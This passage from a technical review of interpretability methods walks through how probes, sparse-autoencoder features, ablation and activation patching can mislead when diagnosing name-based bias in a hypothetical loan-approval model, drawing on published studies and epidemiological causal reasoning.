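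For the loan model, the researcher can divide the 40 names into two arbitrary sets and train a second probe to tell them apart. If the second probe is nearly as accurate as the first, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence. She can also test the original probe on names that were not in its training data. If it classifies those correctly, it has found something the names share, but that could still be social class or foreignness. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) proposes editing the text to vary such a correlated attribute while holding the target fixed. If the probe's score changes, the probe is not measuring the target alone.

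### F may be the best of many candidates

SAE searches involve a very large number of comparisons. A dictionary of 16,384 features in each of four layers gives 65,536 candidates. If none of them responded to the applicant's group and the researcher tested each at the 5% level, she should expect

65,536 × 0.05 ≈ 3,277

false alarms. If 200 features really did respond, and she detected all of them, about 94% of her discoveries would still be false. She could easily find one among them whose top texts suggest a story about race.

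One standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a feature would need a p-value below about 0.0000008. Other standard methods are less strict and limit the expected share of false discoveries among the features selected. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adapts one of these, called knockoffs, to SAEs. The method generates an artificial counterpart for each feature, with similar statistical properties but no connection to the outcome, and keeps only features that clearly outperform their counterparts.

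Even when the top-ranked feature really does go together with bias, the link tends to look stronger than it is, because luck helped the feature rank first. The researcher should choose F on one set of applications and measure it on another. If its 0.8 falls to 0.3 on the second set, the first figure was inflated.

Corrections of this kind deal only with chance. Changing a name makes a real difference to many activations, so with enough pairs many features will pass even the Bonferroni threshold, including features that don't influence the decision. The list of candidates also depends on the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. In one case, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared, so a second dictionary might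 not contain F.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a version of BERT that had random weights and had therefore learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and checked whether its main directions of variation correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, without correction for multiple comparisons. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

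Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so "awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations. Because the probe is trained, it can learn which activations go with good reviews even though the network is untrained. Similarly, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs trained on random networks often produced features that scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained networks. A clear label for F is therefore not strong evidence that the model learned F, let alone that it uses F.

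The remedy that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher makes *B* copies of the network with random weights, applies the whole analysis to each, and counts the number *k* that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In a test on 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random networks.

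A failed test means that the probe's score gives no evidence of anything beyond what the words themselves supply, though BERT may still have the information. The choice of random network also matters. In a test with place names, the researchers kept the learned representations of individual words in Pythia-160M, a small language model, and randomized only the layers above them. Those word representations already explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. The comparison therefore measured only what the later layers add, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead of the randomized one.

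A probe could probably sort the 40 familiar names almost as well using a randomized copy of the loan model as it could using the real one. With unfamiliar names, the probe should do worse on the copy than on the real model, because random weights are unlikely to represent two group-B names similarly. If it does, training has taught the real model something about the groups. But F and G would both pass this test, because the model learned both. The paper calls this problem non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. It therefore considers the random-network test a low bar.

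### When an association is enough

Correlation is still a sensible place to start. Training a probe takes one run of the model per text, while removing each of 65,536 features in turn would take 65,536 runs for every application. Correlation also narrows the search considerably. Tiwari and colleagues found only 12 features shared between their two top-100 lists, but chance would have produced 0.6. They improved the selection by also considering how active each feature was on the actual questions. Removing 16 features chosen this way changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that best matched the probe's direction.

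Ravichander and colleagues point out that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If well-designed probes can't detect the applicant's group at any layer, a group feature probably doesn't explain the gap, although the model might encode the group in a form the probes can't detect.

An association may be enough for monitoring. Doctors use HDL cholesterol to estimate the risk of a heart attack, even though raising it has not proved a good treatment. A bank could use F to choose which refusals a person should review, whether or not F caused them. The bank can check for bias based on names more directly by resubmitting the application under a different name. A monitor is more useful for cues that are hard to swap, such as the writing styles that Van Koevering and Field studied.

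However, F can predict the refusals only while its association with them remains stable. If F predicts them partly through a correlate such as postcode, it may stop doing so when the bank starts lending in another city. An update to the model could also change the association, so the bank would need to keep checking F against measured gaps in the model's outputs.

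## What it shows when removing the feature reduces bias

Removing F should show whether F or the separate signal G lowers the chance of approval, which correlation can't. The 8-point gap should narrow if F causes part of it and stay the same if F is only a by-product of the name. The experiment therefore tests whether F is necessary for the bias, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the result depends on how F is removed, and it can make F look like a cause when it isn't or hide its effect when it is.

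### Four ways to remove a feature

Suppose, for simplicity, that F is exactly 1.1 on every group-B copy and 0.3 on every group-A copy. Zero ablation sets F to 0 on all of them. Mean ablation sets it to its overall average, 0.7. Resampling gives each copy the value of F from another copy chosen at random. Projection works on the whole activation *h* and removes whatever lies along the feature's direction *v*. If *v* has length 1, the new activation is

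*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

For *h* = (2, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product *h* · *v* is 2, so *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *v*. Projection can remove more than zeroing an SAE feature does, because other features may point partly along *v* and lose that component too.

Now suppose that the whole gap comes from 80 borderline applications, which the model refuses whenever F exceeds 0.5.

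| Method | F becomes | Approvals, group A and group B | Question it answers: what would the model decide if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 or 1.1 | 60% and 52% | |
| Zero | 0 | 60% and 60% | F were never active? |
| Mean | 0.7 | 52% and 52% | F had its average value for everyone? |
| Resampling | 0.3 or 1.1, at random | About 56% and 56% | F varied as usual but had nothing to do with the applicant? |
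| Projection | 0, along with anything else along *v* | 60% and 60%, if nothing else lies along *v* | later layers could read nothing along *v*? |

All four methods close the gap, but zeroing F makes the model approve more of group B, while averaging F makes it refuse more of group A. A report that says only "ablating F removed the bias" omits this difference.

None of the replacement values is automatically neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect a component to rest at zero. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) makes an exception for units such as SAE features, which are normally at zero. An average can be just as artificial. If two neurons' joint activations always lie on a circle, their mean is the circle's centre, a point the activations never reach.

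*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the methods on a common scale. On this scale, 1 is the feature's own value, −1 is its value on the matched input from the other class, and 0 is halfway between. Mean ablation of F on a group-B copy gives a dose of 0. Zeroing F gives −1.75, well beyond the group-A value of −1, so the two experiments differ in strength as well as in kind.

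Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing a value deletes information about the input, as intended, but may also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. To limit spoofing, they replace the value with the constant that changes the model's predictions least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as averaging. Most of the damage measured with the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value, not the loss of information. They tested whole components, not single directions, so the proportions may differ for a feature like F.

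### Amnesic probing

Projection is the basis of the best-known attempt to test whether a model uses what a probe can read. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations and projected out the directions it used. They then trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until a classifier did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they checked how well BERT could still predict words from the altered activations. This removal method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), and its inventors had proposed it for debiasing models.

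Deleting many directions would harm any model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. When BERT could see the words it had to predict, it normally got about 94% of them right. Removing information about coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) reduced this to 61.9%, while removing random directions reduced it to 89.7%. BERT did not need information about where phrases begin for this test. A probe could detect that information with 85% accuracy, but removing it slightly raised BERT's accuracy on words, from 94.0% to 94.2%.

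Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing the property (0.085, p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase result alone shows that a probe can detect a property even when removing it has no effect.

The method was less precise than it seemed. To remove grammatical dependencies, such as which word is the subject of which verb, it had to delete 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell to 7.1%, but removing dimensions at random also lowered it, to 12.3%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties with two more precise methods. For each category, mean projection removes the direction that runs from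 the average activation of all other categories to the average of that category. LEACE also removes few directions, and is proven to remove all the information about the property that a linear classifier could use.

| Property removed | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
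| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

The figures are BERT's accuracy on words after each removal, and each "Random" column shows the accuracy after removing as many random directions as the method to its left removed. With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that BERT used those properties. With the newer methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal. The original study's general conclusion that BERT uses these properties still held, but the sizes of the effects changed greatly. Removing dependencies lowered accuracy by 85 points with INLP but by only 7 to 15 with the newer methods, where it was no longer the most damaging removal.

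Elazar and colleagues' second check was to give the model the correct labels back and retrain its final step. If only the property is missing, accuracy should recover. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did this for dependencies, accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE but only to 87% after INLP, which had evidently destroyed other information too.

With two groups of names, mean projection removes a single direction, the difference between the groups' average activations. This changes the model much less than deleting hundreds of directions would. But the difference also reflects anything else that distinguishes the two groups of names, such as social class, and information encoded non-linearly could survive.

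### A smaller gap in a damaged model

If removing F damages the loan model so badly that it decides half of all the copies by coin toss, approvals move toward 50%, from 60% to 55% for group A and from 52% to 51% for group B. This halves the gap from 8 points to 4, even if F contributed nothing to it. The gap also shrinks if approvals fall close to zero. If the damaged model approves only a tenth as many copies from each group, the rates are 6% and 5.2%. The gap is then below one point, but group B is still 13% less likely than group A to be approved, as before.

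The matched pairs can reveal random decisions. The intact model gives the two copies different decisions in 110 of the 1,000 pairs, while the randomized model would do so in about 400. A real repair should bring the number below 110. The researcher should also check that the model still approves sound applicants and refuses unsound ones, which would reveal both kinds of damage.

In *GKnow* (2026), a study of how gender bias and knowledge about gender overlap inside models, removing gender-related neurons from the open model Olmo lowered the probability of "he" and "she" in sentences about stereotyped occupations, as intended, but raised the probability of words that did not fit, such as verbs. Someone who measured only the pronouns could count this as progress. Debiasing methods other than ablation can also have side effects. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*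 (2021) found that most techniques made models worse at modelling language, and therefore questioned whether some had reduced bias at all. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reported the same side effect for most of the methods it compared with its own.

Hu and colleagues describe a similar problem in neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupted their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region soon recovered their song. The sudden silencing had disturbed the areas that receive signals from the region, so the immediate loss of song was poor evidence of what the region itself did. Ablating a feature during a run is more like the sudden silencing, because later layers have not adapted to the feature's absence.

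### Two features that each suffice

An unchanged gap can be misleading too. Suppose that the model refuses the 80 borderline applications if either F or G is high, and that a group-B name raises both.

| Removed | Group-B approvals | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 8 points |
| F | 52% | 8 points |
| G | 52% | 8 points |
| F and G | 60% | 0 points |

Each feature is sufficient for the bias and neither is necessary, so a researcher who removes them one at a time would dismiss both as causes. Removing F alone leaves the gap unchanged, as it would if F were a by-product of the name and only G caused the bias. Removing G alone distinguishes the two cases, because it closes the gap if F is a by-product but leaves it at 8 points if F is sufficient.

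Epidemiologists have a standard model for this situation, which Kenneth Rothman introduced. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease. Each condition in the set is a component cause. Smoking is a component cause of lung cancer, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. Most smokers develop the disease only if they are also susceptible to it, and other sets of conditions can produce it without smoking. Most known causes of disease are also neither sufficient nor necessary, yet blocking one can prevent many cases. In the loan model, a high F and a borderline application form one sufficient cause, and a high G and a borderline application form another.

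The percentages of an effect attributed to each cause need not add up to 100% in this model. Rothman and Greenland give invented rates of head and neck cancer of 12 per 100,000 among people who smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink and 4 among those who only smoke. Without smoking, the first group's rate would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Without drinking, it would fall from 12 to 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. These add up to more than 100% because cases that require both are counted twice. Similarly, if the loan model refused borderline applicants only when both F and G were high, removing either feature would close the whole gap, and each would seem to account for 100% of it. In the example where either feature is enough, each seems to account for none of it. The percentages by which separate ablations reduce a bias are therefore not shares of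 a total.

Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, show that redundancy can hide part of a cause's effect even in a perfect study. In their invented example, 5 of 100 people with a certain gene variant get liver cancer within 12 years, compared with 3 of 100 otherwise identical people without it. The difference is two cases, a risk ratio of 1.7, but the variant caused three of the five. One of those three people would have developed the cancer later in the study anyway, from a separate set of causes including hepatitis C and alcohol. Counting that case toward the variant's effect raises the ratio to 2.5. With more such cases, a true cause could seem to have no effect. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of epidemiologic methods, describes the underlying difference as one between two questions, "what if?" and "why does it happen?". Ablation addresses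 the first, while the claim that "F causes the bias" is usually an answer to the second.

Mueller applies the problem to language models, using a philosopher's example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In what he calls overdetermination, both rocks hit together and either alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time finds no cause. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's does nothing, but his would have broken the bottle had she missed. Researchers can discover this second cause only after removing the first. Mueller concludes that searches that test one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. He recommends testing sets of components, and also activating a component where it is normally inactive. In the example with feature F, raising F on group-A copies would produce refusals even though removing it from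 group-B copies changes nothing.

He also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push an output the same way, their effects usually add up, so removing one should still change the output. The exact zeros in the table are an extreme case. By contrast, researchers had already found preemption in real models.

### Self-repair after ablation

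McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. One layer at a time, they removed the output of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between words. They expected the model's score for its preferred answer to fall by at least as much as the removed output had contributed directly. It often fell by less, because later layers changed what they contributed. When the removed output came from a middle layer, these changes restored about 70% of the loss.

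*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same self-repair in several families of models when single heads were removed, using ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Perhaps 30% of it came from the step where the model divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a component tends to reduce that size, so the remaining activations are scaled up. Zero ablation disturbed this step most, and in one case it raised the score for the correct word even though the removed head had been supporting that word. Some apparent self-repair is therefore caused by the experiment itself.

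Researchers have since disagreed about what the rest is. GPT-2 small has three heads that contribute most to completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, and eight known backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing the three main heads changed the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. They also prove that measuring individual components in the intact model can't always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

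Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the compensating parts are active all along. Suppose one component adds 1 to the score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has switched on. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later directions tested responded in proportion to the signal from one or two central neurons, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. They chose the directions for their link to words about truth, so the share may not be typical. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both patterns in one small model. As the researchers removed ten heads in turn, the backup response grew and the suppression faded.

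If a later component cancels most of the effect of F, the bias feature, then the small change from ablating F accurately measures its net contribution to the gap. But if a dormant backup takes over when F is ablated, F may produce the whole gap in ordinary use and still appear harmless when removed. None of these experiments measured bias, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether features, as opposed to layers, have backups.

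*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* identified 400 neurons without which a classifier could no longer tell stereotypical from anti-stereotypical text. Removing them did not significantly reduce the model's likelihood of producing biased text. The paper's explanation is that many other neurons carry the same signal, and that the representations entering the first layer already contain much of it. That is plausible, but the classifier may have relied on neurons that the model doesn't use to produce biased text. Removing the 400 neurons together with the other suspected sources of the signal could have distinguished between these explanations.

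Testing every combination is impractical, since 65,536 features form more than 2 billion pairs. Gong and colleagues offer a method that needs fewer tests but requires a good initial guess about which component matters. It measures how much the effect of removing each other component grows once that first component is removed. In the loan example, the effect of removing G would grow from 0 to 8 points once F was removed. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other heads that did similar damage, so the method was detecting backups specifically for the three heads removed in the first test.

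### What each result justifies

Suppose removing F narrows the gap from 8 points to 3, the model still judges risk well, fewer pairs receive different decisions, and removing random directions has no effect. The researcher can conclude that part of the gap on these applications depends on F, or on something that shares its direction. Hu and colleagues would call this causal relevance rather than a causal role, because the result doesn't show what F does in the computation. She can't conclude that 5 of the 8 points normally pass through F, since removing F may have set it to a value it never has for either group. She also can't assume the edit is safe for other groups. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), some ablations of demographic features increased bias.

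If the gap stays at 8 points, deleting F in that way doesn't fix the bias on those applications, but F may still contribute to it. She should first check that the removal worked by training a new probe on the later layers to see whether they still contain information about the applicant's group. If they do, that information reaches them by another route, and she should remove F together with the most likely alternatives.

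Still, a null result is some evidence against F being a cause, because most of the self-repair measured so far is partial. If F produced the whole gap and the model compensated for 70% of the loss, removing F should still narrow the gap by about 2.4 points, or 24 approvals in 1,000. This assumes that decisions behave like the scores McGrath and colleagues measured, which nobody has shown for bias. But 24 changed decisions would be easy to see in a model that runs without random sampling. If none change, F is more likely to be a by-product of the name than a cause whose removal the model fully compensates for.

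## How much of the bias passes through the feature

Removing F doesn't show how much of the 8-point gap normally passes through it. Activation patching gives a better estimate because it replaces F's value with a natural one. In each matched pair, the researcher overwrites F on the group-B copy with its value from the group-A copy, which is the same application under the other name. The later layers then recalculate whatever depends on F, while every other signal from the name reaches them unchanged.

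### Direct and indirect effects

Patching lets us treat F as a mediator, a variable through which a cause has some or all of its effect. Let Y(name, F) be the approval rate when the applications carry one group's names and F has the value it takes under either the same group's names or the other's. Two of the four combinations are ordinary runs, and the other two are patched runs.

| | F of A | F of B |
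|---|---|---|
| Group-A name | 60% | 55% |
| Group-B name | 54% | 52% |

The total effect of changing the name is the gap itself:

total effect = Y(B, F of B) − Y(A, F of A) = 52 − 60 = −8

The indirect effect is the change in the output when we set the feature F to its group-B value but keep the original name. The direct effect is the change when we switch to a group-B name but hold F at its original value.

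indirect effect = Y(A, F of B) − Y(A, F of A) = 55 − 60 = −5

direct effect = Y(B, F of A) − Y(A, F of A) = 54 − 60 = −6

By this calculation, F can produce 5 of the 8 points, or 62.5% of the gap. But when the researcher sets F to its group-A value on the group-B copies, approvals rise only from 52% to 54%, which is 2 points, or 25% of the gap.

Both figures are correct. They differ because F and the other routes from the name to the decision overlap. In the simplest case, the net loss of 80 approvals per 1,000 applications consists of 20 that only F causes, 30 that only the other routes cause, and 30 that either can cause alone. Moving F on the group-A copies loses 20 + 30 = 50 approvals. Restoring F on the group-B copies recovers only 20, because the other routes still cause the 30 overlapping refusals.

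The direct and indirect effects add up to −11 rather than −8 because both include those 30 applications. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which Judea Pearl first presented in 2001, gives the relation that always holds, which is that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The reverse change here, from a group-B name to a group-A name while F keeps its group-B value, raises approvals from 52% to 55%, so the total effect is −5 − 3 = −8. If the effects through F and the other routes simply added up, the two ways of patching would give the same share.

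Studies handle the overlap differently. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which brought this method to language models, measures both effects from the same unpatched run, as does *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026). *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers gender bias in models that process images, measures the indirect effect and defines the direct effect as the rest of the total. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats the indirect effect as the remainder. These conventions give different results for the loan model.

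| Convention | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure both from the group-A run | −6 | −5 | −11 |
| Direct effect is the remainder | −3 | −5 | −8 |
| Indirect effect is the remainder | −6 | −2 | −8 |

The baseline matters too. If the researcher starts from the group-B run and uses the first convention, the indirect effect is 2 points instead of 5. The claim "62.5% of the bias passes through F" is therefore incomplete without the baseline and convention. Joshi and colleagues want interpretability papers to name their estimand, the exact quantity they are trying to measure. For patching, it would be enough to print all four approval rates, since readers could then calculate any version they need. A bank deciding whether to edit F needs to know the edit would recover 2 points. The 5-point figure matters more to someone asking whether F could produce a gap if the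 other routes were closed.

### Patching in both directions

In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda treat the two directions of patching as different tests. To test whether an activation is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers copy it from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is necessary.

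If the behaviour is the extra refusals under group-B names, F is sufficient for 5 points of the gap but necessary for only 2. With complete redundancy, where either F or another signal is enough for every refusal, the sufficiency test would show all 8 points and the necessity test none. If the model refused only when both signals were present, the sufficiency test would show none and the necessity test all 8. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a cause entirely.

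Whether an experiment tests necessity or sufficiency depends on what the researcher is trying to explain. Heimersheim and Nanda call the run with the behaviour "clean" and the other "corrupted". These labels are natural when only one prompt has a right answer, but arbitrary when the prompts differ in the name they contain. If the researcher wants to explain the extra approvals under group-A names, copying the feature's value from the group-A run into the other run tests sufficiency rather than necessity, although the experiment is the same. It is clearer to say which run's value was copied into which.

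*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) also defines a separate estimator for each direction and warns that patching can hide interactions between mediators. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, asks that patching restore the behaviour, that ablation destroy it, and that the effect carry over to examples not used in the search.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

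Vig and colleagues explain mediation with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their health, so the drug affects their health both directly and through the aspirin. In their experiments, an internal component of the model corresponds to the aspirin.

They gave models of the GPT-2 family prompts such as "The nurse said that". They divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, here "he", by the probability of the stereotypical "she". The ratio was 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", it became 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change:

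13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" measures an indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the prompt but giving some of the neurons at that word the values they have for "man". It measures a direct effect by changing the word to "man" and holding those neurons at their original values. The study used 2,873 prompts, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. The average total effect of changing the word was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect comes from training. Some of it is ordinary grammar, since "the man" should make "he" more likely.

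In GPT-2 small, changing 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as changing all of them. Of the neurons in this smaller set, 57% were in the word embeddings, where the text enters the model, or in the first layer after them. Changing every neuron at "nurse" to its value for "man" has to reproduce the total effect, because it is equivalent to changing the word. The earliest neurons may do little more than record which word is in the prompt, which makes the 4% result less informative.

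The results for attention heads, the units that move information between words, are more useful. The researchers used prompts of the form "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". They then replaced "she" with "he". Patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six that their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. However, many of the other heads reduced the effect, so the total that the 10 heads matched was smaller than it would have been without that reduction.

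Vig and colleagues also checked whether the effects of components add up. For attention heads, the sum of the individual effects was within about 11% of the effect of patching them all together. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects summed to only 4.0, against 112.3 for patching them all together. They conclude that neurons amplify one another. But some of this gap could come from measuring the effect as a ratio, because independent effects on a ratio multiply rather than add. If 400 neurons each independently raised the ratio by 1%, their individual effects would sum to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 54.

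For individual heads, they also compared the two directions of patching, which give 5 points and 2 in the loan example. The two results were usually similar in GPT-2, where a line fitted to them had a slope of 1.04, with some scatter (R² = 0.78). Routes therefore need not overlap, but this check covered small components one at a time, and a feature that carries much of a gap could behave differently. The effect was also concentrated in a few heads in two other models that predict the next word. In BERT, this concentration depended on how the researchers scored the possible continuations.

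Later studies have extended the method to more components and other kinds of input. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) traces several components together and still uses the ratio from Vig and colleagues to measure gender bias. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* reverses the gender cues in an image and measures the change in the probability that the model answers "yes" to a question about the person's occupation.

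Van Koevering and Field patched one layer at a time between prompts written in styles more typical of women and of men. Patching layers 0 to 7 changed the output most. They infer that these layers contain specific representations of style that a correction could target. They may be right, but a patch this early also replaces much of the wording. Their measure also counts any change in the predicted words, even if it does not make the reply plainer or less formal.

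### A patch that creates its own effect

Patching a single direction can change the output even if the model's normal activity along that direction doesn't affect the decision. Suppose two of the loan model's internal numbers are *a* and *b*. The number *a* is 0 under a group-A name and 2 under a group-B name, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use *b*, and a higher *b* leads to more refusals, but *b* is 0 under both names. Neither number can contribute to the gap.

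Now suppose the researcher patches along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2, from the group-B run into the group-A run. The new activation is

*h*′ = *h*(A) + [(*h*(B) − *h*(A)) · *v*] *v* = (0, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

The patch has raised *b* from 0 to 1, a value it never has under either name.

| What she copies from the group-B run | (*a*, *b*) afterwards | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
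| Only *a* | (2, 0) | None |
| Only *b* | (0, 0) | None |
| Both *a* and *b* | (2, 0) | None |
| The component along the diagonal | (1, 1) | More refusals |

The diagonal direction combines *a*, which differs between the groups, with *b*, which influences decisions. It looks like an ideal bias feature because it differs between the groups and patching it changes decisions, even though *a* and *b* are not connected in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

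They found a case in GPT-2 small, using a task where the model must complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. To do so, the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries this information. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. One search covered the wide intermediate step of a layer's feedforward part, where the model computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into 768. At least three quarters of the dimensions at this step don't affect anything later, so many directions like *a* can exist there. The other search covered the residual stream, the main list of activations that every layer reads and adds to.

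| What they patched | Feedforward step | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The figures show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. In the feedforward step, the learned direction had a substantial effect, but most of it disappeared without the disconnected part. Patching the whole step slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as Makelov and colleagues expect of a direction that the model really uses.

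Researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect in the feedforward step after replacing that step's weights with random ones. This is good evidence that the search can create an effect instead of discovering one. They also changed which city GPT-2 XL gave for a landmark by patching a direction of the same kind.

### The reply and the state of the dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed. They argue that "illusion" is the wrong word for such directions, because they reflect how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect later layers, so even a direction that the model uses can have a disconnected part.

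Their main example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. It computes three hidden numbers (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second plus the third, so it returns *x*. The test would reject the third number, which is the obvious direction to call faithful, because only 20% of its effect remains when Wu and colleagues remove its disconnected part.

That 20% depends on scaling. Removing part of a direction makes it shorter. If the researcher rescales the remainder to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the full effect returns. This also happens with the supposedly illusory direction in this network, so the test can't distinguish the two. Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable here, but the reason differs slightly from the one they give.

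They also object that patching the feedforward direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A 50% drop in the model's preference could mean that the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, which wouldn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues respond in their paper that several components usually contribute to an answer, and three with an effect of this size would change it. For bias, it would be best to report both the drop in preference and the share of answers changed, since a bank cares about decisions but a feature may be only one of several causes.

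Another objection is that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in the experiment on facts on a single pair of facts, so the direction may just insert the other answer. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, where they tested the direction on sentences with new names, objects and templates.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the feedforward step might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that patching one would reveal it. They consider this unlikely, partly because the effect persists with random weights and partly because almost any feedforward step between two communicating components should contain a direction that produces it. They recommend patching the residual stream and checking a direction's role in other ways. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows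 this advice and chooses its directions for their independence from one another rather than their effect on the output.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, treat the illusion as one case of a wider problem. A patch combines values from two runs, which can create an activation that no real input produces. If the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 41% farther from the centre than the farthest natural points. The researchers found such departures from natural activations with three common methods. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate pathways that are normally inactive, as raising *b* does.

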